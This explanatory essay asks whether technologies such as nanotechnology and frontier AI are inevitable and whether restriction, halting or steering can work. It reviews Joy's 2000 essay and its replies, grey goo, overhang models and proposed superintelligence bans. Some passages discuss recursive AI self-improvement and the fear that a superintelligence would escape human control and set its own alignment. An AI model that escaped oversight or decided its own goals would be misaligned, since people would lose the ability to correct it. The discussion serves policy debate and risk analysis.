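# Is rapid technological change inevitable, and can it be guided toward the greater good?

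## What the dispute is about

Some people hold that certain technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides about them. If they are right about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or about machines that build objects atom by atom, a law against the research can change little beyond who gets there first. Otherwise, people have some choice about what to build, and the question is how they should use that choice. The strong form of the belief, which scholars call technological determinism, is that technology develops by its own logic of efficiency and society rearranges itself around the results. Scholars in a rival school that emerged in the 1980s, the social shaping of technology, study the choices, often unconscious, that people make when they design a device or direct a research programme.

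For AI and nanotechnology, the argument took its present shape in 2000, with a magazine essay and the replies to it.

### Joy's essay and the replies

In mid-March 2000, *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about the digital age, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an 11,000-word cover story by Bill Joy. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) could end in human extinction, since small groups might one day need only knowledge to use them for mass destruction. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant choosing not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge or technology. According to Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, Joy was giving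 at least one talk a week on the subject by October, and people were comparing his essay to Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a nuclear bomb.

Replies came quickly, and not all were wholly for or against Joy. Within days, the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, in The Globe and Mail (2000), agreed with him that thinking computers threaten human survival and that AI should be restrained. Sawyer disagreed about the other two technologies, because he found it unconscionable to tell a child with leukaemia that genetic research was over. In April, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, objected in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had looked at technology alone and left out the governments, courts, markets and protesters that slow and redirect it. The philosopher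 Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and complained that Joy himself had drawn the Einstein parallel in an interview.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts first made Joy worry, acknowledged the dangers. But in *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), he objected that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground.

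*Wired*'s July issue gave about ten pages to 85 reader responses to Joy. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, reports that most were favourable, which disappointed its writer, who had looked forward to seeing Joy demolished. Joy and Kurzweil were still debating in December 2001, when they recorded the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), a discussion of whether to embrace such a future or try to stop it.

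### Molecular nanotechnology

The nanotechnology that alarmed Joy was a proposal, mostly by the engineer Eric Drexler, who set it out in 1986 in *Engines of Creation* (later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*). He started from the living cell. Its ribosomes are molecular machines that read instructions from a strand of RNA and join amino acids into a protein in the order the strand specifies. So nature already has programmable machines that build complicated molecules to a plan. Chemists, by contrast, mostly mix molecules and let them collide at random. If a molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, mixing will seldom replace one chosen atom without affecting the others.

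Drexler expected engineers to first learn to design proteins that fold predictably, then use protein machines to build tougher machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond. The result would be what he called an assembler, a device that holds a workpiece, brings a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, bonds it there, and repeats the operation under the control of a molecular tape. An assembler could make almost anything that natural law allows, including another assembler.

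That last ability frightened people. If each machine copies itself once per cycle, one machine becomes about a billion after thirty cycles and a billion billion after sixty, provided the raw material lasts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical work on such devices, quotes Drexler's 1986 warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as grey goo.

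Drexler came to regret the name, and in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". Runaway replication breaks no physical law, but he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had concluded that machines that don't copy themselves would do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently, perhaps in a factory the size of a desktop printer. Nobody would then have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He still worried about deliberate use of the technology by competing people and states. He also complained that "nanotechnology" had come to cover a wide range of almost unrelated research. The longer name, molecular nanotechnology, is therefore useful for distinguishing the original proposal from nanoscale coatings and powders, which have little to do with it.

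### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as the technology improves. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* uses a moving definition of this kind, covering highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Legislatures usually want a firmer definition. The California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This threshold is easy to check against a company's records, but it stays fixed as models improve. Over time it may cover models that nobody would call advanced, or miss a dangerous one trained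 with less computation.

The people who answered Joy in 2000 disagreed about AI, one of the three technologies on his list. Sawyer feared thinking computers more than the other two. Brown and Duguid called worries about robots premature, and thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but none existed by 2020.

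As of December 2026, frontier models write and debug software, run experiments and contribute to research mathematics; Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions an 87-year-old problem that AI helped settle. They also work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks twice that long. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, another leading developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models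 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does far less in messy real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. The two findings are compatible, since METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

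METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but it calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. OpenAI uses the term recursive self-improvement for the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. The feared result is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. This process resembles the assembler that builds assemblers. In both cases, the product helps make more of itself or a better version, and a society that waits to see what happens may act too late. The resemblance is limited because a model that helps train its successor still needs chips, electricity and, for now, many engineers.

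### Four claims in one word

When somebody calls a technology inevitable, they may be making any of four claims:

1. Arrival: somebody will build it at some time.
2. Timing: it will come by roughly a given date.
3. Form: it will come in a given design, at a given scale, in given hands.
4. Effects: it will do given things to society.

People move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Drexler made all four in a single chapter, though with some care. The emergence of assemblers "seems almost inevitable", he wrote, because each step toward them brings the next within reach and pays for itself. He wrote that they would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, that they would be programmable machines of a fairly definite kind, and that they would bring changes as profound as the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons together. He applied the word "inevitable" only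 to their arrival, and he made an exception for a world that destroyed itself or imposed worldwide controls, so an advocate of such controls could accept the claim.

Kurzweil also used the word "inevitable", but for a different reason. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a trend toward miniaturization across all of technology, with many separate projects pursuing it for different ends. That is a fair reason to expect engineers to keep making smaller things, but a much weaker reason to expect an assembler in particular.

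Nuclear power shows that some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Brown and Duguid recall that in the 1950s, when industrial reactors were barely past the planning stage, futurists were already predicting a miniature one in every house. They expected reactors to get smaller and cheaper, go into mass production and quickly become available to everyone. Enthusiasts also forecast the end of the power monopolies, the death of the city and the decline of the corporation. The arrival claim was true, since nuclear power stations now supply electricity. The rest failed. Reactors did not spread quickly or reach households, and cities and corporations still exist.

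Brown and Duguid credit the environmental movement, antinuclear protest, regulators, treaties, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They do not ask how much of the result came from engineering, and the household reactor seems unlikely to have thrived even without protests. The example is therefore better evidence that the claims are separable than of what separated them. "Nuclear power" is also such a broad label that its arrival was a safe bet, but a householder in 1955 could have learned very little about the future from that prediction.

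Timing belongs on the list as a separate question because so much policy depends on it. Suppose a restriction delays a technology by ten years but does not prevent it. The restriction has failed if all that matters is whether the technology arrives, but it has succeeded for someone who needs those ten years to develop a vaccine or a defence. *Responses to Joy in Wired* quotes Kurzweil granting that narrow relinquishment would not solve the problem but would give defensive technologies time to develop.

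### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any rule that limits research or development, and restrictions vary widely in strength. The mildest is a funding condition, where a government declines to pay for a line of work or attaches terms to its grants. Private donors and other countries can still pay for it. A licence requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before doing the work. An export control requires permission before equipment, materials or know-how can cross a border, so it mostly slows foreigners. A moratorium stops the work but is meant to end when stated conditions are met, while a ban has no planned end.

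This order is only rough. Where one government pays for nearly all of a field, a funding condition can restrict research more than a licence that the regulator grants to every applicant. The breadth of a restriction matters as well as its strength. Kurzweil thought he and Joy differed mainly over how broad relinquishment should be, since one can give up all technology, a field such as nanotechnology, or a single type of device. He supported a proposed guideline of the last kind, which would have nanotechnologists give up only machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Relinquishment also has to be enforced. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whom *Responses to Joy in Wired* also quotes, was wary of any version that exempts its own enforcers, who would then hold the technology everybody else had given up.

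### Three positions

Some argue that restriction fails because the work moves to other people or places, and careful developers who obey the rules fall behind careless ones who don't. Advocates of a halt reply that people can stop dangerous research, at least until they know how to do it safely, and that the possible losses are too great to proceed before then. Advocates of steering would let technology as a whole advance but try to change the order, pace or form in which particular technologies arrive, for instance by developing a protection before the danger it guards against.

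These positions concern particular technologies, and one person can hold several. Sawyer wanted a brake on AI but thought nanotechnology could not be kept from the public, since a thief would need to smuggle only one microscopic machine out of the laboratory. Drexler called the arrival of assemblers almost inevitable but still thought the technology could be steered. A review of his book, Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, reports his view that nobody can slow change, but better foresight can direct it toward safer ends.

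Much of the disagreement is about facts. If one team stops, how soon does another reach the same result? When a government restricts a line of research, how much of the work ends and how much moves elsewhere? Rival companies or states might agree to slow down together, but only if each can check that the others are complying, and it is unclear how well they can. The case for steering depends on whether governments have ever chosen a direction for technology and got roughly the result they wanted.

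Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on all of that, because halting technology and steering it both require someone to judge which technologies are worth having. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone can. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance, and says that people cannot settle the question even with decades of hindsight. He objects that Joy wanted people to make such judgements in advance.

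## The case that restriction would fail or backfire

Opponents of restriction often argue both that it would fail, because somebody would build the technology anyway, and that it would backfire, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had tried. These are separate claims. A ban can fail without doing much damage if everyone ignores it, and it can do great harm even when it works perfectly, for example if the technology would have cured cancer.

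Kurzweil and More made both arguments against Joy in 2000. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, made a sweeping version of the first for AI, on behalf of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate every job in the economy. In November 2026 Noah Smith, who writes about economics on the blog Noahpinion, applied it to an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that runs away to superintelligence. Between them, they supply these premises for the claim that restriction would fail:

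1. Many separate groups can work on the technology, or soon will be able to.
2. Each group has a strong incentive to build it, such as profit, military advantage or the relief of disease.
3. Nobody can draw a clean line between the dangerous work and the useful work, so a restriction must cover nearly everything or miss its target.
4. No authority can make every group comply.
5. So somebody will build it.

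The claim that restriction would backfire rests on four possible harms, the last of which comes from recent work on pausing AI:

6. The work moves to people who are less careful.
7. Everyone else goes without the cures and defences that the technology would have provided.
8. Enforcement requires surveillance and coercion on a frightening scale.
9. Computing power or other capacity builds up during a pause, so progress jumps when the pause ends.

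A critic can defeat the argument that restriction would fail by refuting any one of its steps. The argument that restriction would backfire is harder to answer because it points to several harms, any one of which might be bad enough by itself to make restriction a mistake.

### Why somebody might build it anyway

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2003, a congressman complained that some campaigners wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research and sales. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told the same hearing that nanotechnology was not a single field that could be stopped. By his measurements, electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and at that rate most technology would have nanometre-scale features by the 2020s. Engineers would reach that scale through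 hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself". A regulator would struggle to identify a dangerous step to ban, because each one might be only a denser chip, a better drug carrier or a new coating. Kurzweil concluded that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology.

Chipmakers kept shrinking their components, as Kurzweil predicted, but nobody has built the machines he expected in the 2020s, which would turn information into virtually any product for pennies per pound. The harmless steps have not yet led to the dangerous machine, so a government could have restricted work on assemblers without restricting chips and coatings. Kurzweil himself accepted one such restriction, on machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

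The premises also assume that the technology is possible. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate over such forecasts, Dertouzos objected to presenting wild ideas to the public "as inevitable, or even likely". He thought nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would come. So far his caution has been right about assemblers, but it looks much too strong about AI.

It is hard to define which AI development to restrict. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he had not signed because the criterion was too vague and because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind those who didn't. Lawmakers have since used a more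 precise criterion, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. But this doesn't separate beneficial uses from harmful ones, since the same general-purpose model can help one user with a vaccine and another with a weapon.

Some people go further and say that stopping AI would be like halting technology, since it would shut off the source of nearly all economic growth. In the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a commenter replies that if AI stopped getting smarter at its 2027 level, people would still adapt it to robots and other uses, and economic growth would rise above 5% a year. The figure is a guess, but a society can stop making AI more capable without giving up the AI it already has.

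The incentives against restriction are easier to establish. Kurzweil called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide", and Barnett and colleagues illustrate why with room cleaning. Even with better vacuums, a company needs a person in each room, whereas a company with humanoid robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without human cleaners. They expect the same difference in virtually every job, and so predict that firms and countries that keep human workers will lose to those that don't. They infer from this, and from cases of independent invention, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. They make an exception for technologies with good substitutes and concede that people may be able to delay even a technology that has none.

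If everyone fears the result of building a technology, a strong incentive to build it is also a strong incentive to agree to restrict it. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore that humanity's ability to act together could change. Kulveit admits that humanity coordinates badly now, but thinks a civilization that learned to act deliberately could choose among possible technologies.

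More believed that any such agreement was hopeless because six billion people would not all renounce technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no chance that they could stop every company and hidden group from working on something harder to detect.

How well this applies to AI depends on how many groups could build it. Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs develops AI meant to assist people rather than replace them, thinks very few people can push the frontier forward. In *Technocalvinism*, he mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta and reportedly accepted only after it was raised by $500 million. If talent is that scarce, few groups are capable of building frontier AI, and their employees have real power over what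 gets built. But the scarcity may not last if AI takes over more of the research.

### What the number of groups implies

The many-actors argument has simple mathematics behind it. Suppose *n* groups try to build a technology, each has chance *p* of succeeding, and one group's result has no bearing on another's. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

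1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. With 3 groups, it is about 27%. Stopping groups therefore reduces the chance, but a government would have to stop 14 of the 20 to bring it below one half.

All this assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared barrier stops all 20, such as a physical limit or the loss of a component they all buy from one supplier. The chance that at least one group succeeds then falls from 88% to about 44%, and adding more groups can never raise it above 50%. The barrier cuts each group's own chance from 10% to 5%, but 20 independent groups at 5% would still have about a 64% chance of at least one success. The further drop to 44% comes from the groups all failing together. Laboratories that follow the same approach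 and depend on the same suppliers share many barriers, so counting laboratories overstates the number of independent attempts. Controlling something every group needs can therefore achieve more than rules that stop groups one at a time.

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, the number of groups working on it affects when. If each group succeeds at a steady rate of 1% a year, 20 groups have a combined rate of 20% a year and take 5 years on average. Five groups have a combined rate of 5% and take 20 years. A restriction that stops 15 of the 20 groups would delay the technology by 15 years on average, but not prevent it.

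That example overstates the effect of restriction, because in most young fields the chance of success rises as knowledge and equipment improve. If each group's rate instead doubles every year, five groups have the same combined rate that 20 groups would have had two years earlier, so stopping the other 15 delays success by less than two years.

Smith also argues that restricting AI would gain little time. He was responding to proposals to "pace the frontier", the subject of an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies. In the letter, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, they ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Smith replies that halving the speed of progress would only move an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and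 that preventing one would take a complete halt. He quotes Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, because automation gives such an advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else gets it first. Smith is slightly more hopeful. He thinks sufficiently frightened people could arrange a slowdown, but not a halt.

Halving the speed of AI development doubles the remaining wait, so a slowdown gains more time the earlier it starts. Smith calls the gain "small potatoes" because he expects an intelligence explosion to make alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, obsolete immediately. The superintelligent AI would then decide on its own alignment. His argument depends on this premise, which he mostly asserts. If researchers could use five more years to learn something that still held for a far more capable system,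 those years would matter greatly to anyone who expects a catastrophe without them.

The letter may also ask for something milder than Smith supposes. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On that reading, the letter aims to avoid a sudden acceleration, so Smith's dates for a world at half speed do not show what the policy would achieve. But Smith also argues that avoiding a sudden acceleration would not prevent superhuman AI, because he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years even at the present steady pace.

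### How a restriction could make matters worse

Ray Kurzweil feared in 2000 that if society abandoned broad areas of technology, terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with deadly expertise. Max More compared partial relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. He doubted that even the narrow restrictions Kurzweil favoured would work, since less cautious developers would refuse those too, and concluded that open societies should develop technology faster to have the best defences.

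Both men cared about who builds the technology as well as whether anyone does. A restriction can make it less likely that anyone builds it but more likely that a careless group builds it first. If 3 of the 20 groups, each with a 10% chance of success, are careless and ignore a rule that stops the other 17, the chance that anyone builds the technology falls from 88% to 27%. But the chance that a careless group builds it first rises from about 13% to 27%, because the careful groups are no longer competing. If only the first builder matters, the rule does more harm than good when a careless builder is more than about five times as likely as a careful one to cause a disaster.

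If researchers from the 17 closed groups join the other 3 and raise each one's chance from 10% to 30%, the chance that a careless group builds first reaches about 66%. The rule then backfires even if carelessness makes a disaster only one and a half times as likely. The displacement argument is therefore strong if most of the work moves to other groups, but fairly weak if most of it stops.

Displacement also takes different forms for different technologies. A few people might hide work on a pathogen in a small laboratory. Frontier AI currently needs large data centres full of specialized chips, so the work is more likely to move to another country than underground. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument against the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support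 and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the think tank pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, at about the same time. His announcement is good evidence that a serious competitor exists, but it is not evidence of displacement, because the statement was only an appeal and no work had to leave the United States to escape it.

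#### Lost cures and lost defences

More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of human beings, one at a time, and thought that anyone who held back technologies that might end it was complicit. He likened Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. More agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm. He rejected both conditions, putting the chance of worldwide relinquishment succeeding at practically zero and counting among its harms the billions of people who would go on dying of diseases that the technology might cure.

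Kurzweil worried more that restriction would weaken defences, and used computer viruses as his test case. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Programmers responded to each new virus with better protection, which Kurzweil credited to the wide availability of knowledge about how viruses work. He argued that if governments had restricted that knowledge, the response would have been slower and the attackers might have outpaced the defenders. He expected defences against dangerous nanotechnology to develop in the same way, with "police" nanobots fighting any runaway replicators. He also pointed out that ordinary safety regulation puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a company developing a treatment for a terrorist's new pathogen needs the drug regulator's approval and the terrorist does not.

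Computer viruses seldom kill anyone, however, so programmers could fail to stop one and learn from the failure. Kurzweil answers that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill on a large scale. A more intense response helps only if people survive the first attack in good enough condition to mount it.

The claim that restriction would prevent cures is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it would fail, because research that continued anyway should still produce them. Both claims can be true of a technology that is easier to misuse than to use well. A hidden laboratory might produce a pathogen, but it could hardly run clinical trials and treat millions of patients. If a company developed an AI model openly in another country, however, doctors could use it as readily as criminals could. Someone who expects AI research to move abroad should therefore expect to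 lose fewer cures than someone who expects it to stop.

#### Surveillance

Kurzweil told Congress that relinquishing nanotechnology would require a totalitarian system like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and More thought coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. Some people who want a halt concede part of the point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes global enforcement, restrictions on research and a halt that could last decades, and defends these severe terms as necessary because a single builder anywhere would threaten everyone. The plan restricts research as well as hardware because more efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. A government that enforces such a rule has to control what people may study, which is close to what More feared.

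Permitting the technology would still involve some surveillance. Kurzweil's own programme includes computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and he noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning large numbers of telephone conversations for key words. If small groups can one day cause mass destruction, somebody will have to watch them whether or not the technology is legal. A restriction should therefore be judged by how much surveillance it adds to what people would accept without it. For AI, a restriction may add little while development needs a few enormous data centres, which inspectors can visit without reading anyone's messages. It would add more as chips spread and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

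#### Overhang

An overhang can form when a pause stops developers from training models but lets them keep buying chips. Suppose the computing power available to a developer doubles every year. Over two years without a pause, the developer can train a model after each doubling and study the first before building the second. After a two-year pause, its next model can use four times the computing power of its last.

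*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The paper models the effect mathematically and finds, surprisingly, that in its scenario an early pause lowers the total risk, while a late one raises it. The model includes the risk of keeping a system of a given capability, which accumulates month by month, and the risk of each step up to a more capable system. A pause adds months of exposure to the current system. Afterwards the developer has more computing power and crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the exposure at each of them. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. A pause that starts later raises the total risk because the existing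 system is by then dangerous enough that the added exposure outweighs the later reduction.

In this model, an early pause helps because developers catch up quickly afterwards, although quick catch-up is what people fear about an overhang. The result depends on the monthly risk of a step rising only in proportion to the developer's speed. A step at double speed is then twice as risky each month but takes half as many months, so its total risk is the same. If risk rises more steeply, perhaps because nobody has time to test each system, faster catch-up could make the pause harmful. The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a late pause that does not limit chip purchases, and much weaker against an early pause or a restriction that also limits how many chips developers can accumulate.

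### From "someone will build it" to "we may as well build it"

Barnett and colleagues predict full automation and write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago calls this view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He objects that if the outcome is certain, nobody should need to be recruited to bring it about. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one.

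Mechanize can consistently call full automation inevitable and recruit people to speed it up, because it claims certainty that automation will arrive but leaves the date open. Someone who is sure that a cure for cancer will come by 2060 still has an excellent reason to work for one by 2040. Barnett and colleagues make much the same argument for speeding up full automation, which they think could lead to medical cures that dramatically extend billions of lives.

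But this reply undermines much of the case against restriction. If engineers can hasten the technology's arrival by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it by staying away, and a law can delay it too. Whether to hasten or delay it depends on whether earlier is better, and the technology's inevitability is irrelevant to that question. Mechanize says little about this. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response by another technological determinist, criticizes the company for arguing at length that the technology is inevitable but spending only a paragraph and a half on its benefits, without evidence.

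Barnett himself has given a reason for delay. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level at about 1 in 3 within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within a century. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support or charity instead of wages. Drago doubts that the owners of the machines would keep supporting people who had lost all economic power.

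He also insists that people are responsible for their choices whatever the incentives, and compares blaming incentives to the excuse of following orders. Someone who judges acts only by their results may disagree, because turning down a job at Mechanize changes nothing if an equally good engineer would take it. But this shows only that taking the job does no additional harm, and it gives no reason to take the job other than the salary.

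More's reason for building is harder to dismiss. He wanted open societies to accelerate because he thought worse people would otherwise get there first, so he needed to show only that joining the race can change who wins. But joining usually speeds up the race too. Suppose a careful group joins 20 others, and each of the 21 has a steady 1% chance of succeeding per year. The newcomer has about a 5% chance of being first, and it brings the average date of the first success forward by about three months. That may be worthwhile if most of the others are reckless. If most are already careful, the main effect is to leave three months less for preparing defences, or less time still if the newcomer's arrival frightens the others into hurrying.

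## The case for halting dangerous research

Bill Joy accepted much of what his opponents believed. He expected the new technologies to bring cures and cheap goods, saw companies racing for the profits, and thought that nobody could withdraw an idea once it was known. Unlike his opponents, who concluded that restriction was hopeless, he concluded that people had to stop before they made the dangerous discoveries.

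### Joy's reasoning

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy compared new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb explodes only once, but an engineered microbe or one of Drexler's replicators can copy itself, so the harm can grow far beyond what its maker released. Nuclear weapons also required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that a small group could do what had once taken a state. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that as genetics and nanotechnology turned into work on computers, the barrier to making such things would get very low and finally disappear.

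Joy worried more about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster that nobody foresaw than about villains like those in films. Like Kurzweil, he thought that many small, sensible advances would add up to great power. Kurzweil concluded from this that regulation would fail, but Joy was alarmed because the breakthrough to runaway replication might come suddenly.

Joy doubted that a defence could make the technologies safe. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system can attack the body. He also told Walker that a defence "has to be perfect", because it must stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before. He expected shields to come too late, and thought developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat.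 He also rejected escape into space, since it would leave most people behind and the settlers might take the danger with them. He thought the only realistic choice left was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy overstated how good a defence has to be. Suppose each replicator would make *R* copies, and a defence destroys a fraction *d* of them before they copy. Each one then leaves *R*(1 − *d*) descendants on average, and the population shrinks if this is below one. If *R* is 3, the defence has to destroy more than two thirds of the replicators, and if *R* is 20, more than 95%. For the same reason, vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everybody. But a defence that destroys 95% of a familiar replicator may destroy none of a new one, so Joy's point about unknown threats still holds.

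Joy's premises also cause trouble for his own proposal. If one small group with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, a ban has to be nearly perfect too. His best answer comes from his account of why the United States gave up biological weapons. Creating them would have taken enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. A halt before the discovery only has to restrain the few people able to make it, while a defence afterwards has to hold against everyone who can copy it.

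### What Joy asked for

Joy asked governments for an inspection system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He also wanted talks modelled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He thought those conferences had started about 15 years too late, and he didn't want to repeat the delay.

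Joy admitted that enforcement would be intrusive. Inspectors could detect radioactivity and separate civilian from military nuclear work fairly well. The new technologies were mostly commercial and had no such dividing line, so inspectors would have to look into private companies' secrets, and people would lose some privacy and freedom. Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. But he never listed the research that should stop, so inspectors would not yet have anything definite to look for. He thought humanity first had to agree on what it wanted, and might then understand what to give up.

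Five years later, Joy supported much more specific measures. The Foresight Institute quotes an October 2005 New York Times article in which he and Kurzweil criticized the publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus. They called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Joy had earlier thought this kind of shield could not be built in time.

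### The proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The campaign for a halt now concentrates on superintelligence, and its main premise is that people would lose control of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares this premise with its rivals. Some experts expect a superintelligence to pursue goals incompatible with human interests, after which nobody could regain control. Others expect its builders to keep control, so that the first country to build it could dominate the rest. A third group expects AI to replace much human labour without threatening extinction or overturning the military balance. People who expect the builders to keep control have a reason to race, and those who expect only automation have little reason to support a halt.

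On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, asked the British government in January 2026 to seek an international moratorium, and made the case in print the next month in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In June Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion for an American ban and a treaty. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms.

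| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would leave alone | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Controllable AI tools for problems in health, energy, education and other fields | When there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
| Moratorium, Hunt | Developing superintelligence, by international agreement, with targeted rules for the most powerful models | Beneficial applications | No date; development should proceed only if it is safe and controllable |
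| Ban and treaty, Miotti in Persuasion | Developing superintelligence, in the United States and then worldwide | Not specified, though Miotti asks to prohibit only superintelligence | No end given |
| Sanders–Casar bill, Stan | Building or deploying superintelligence; also, for a time, work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations | Less advanced AI | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new Department of AI is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

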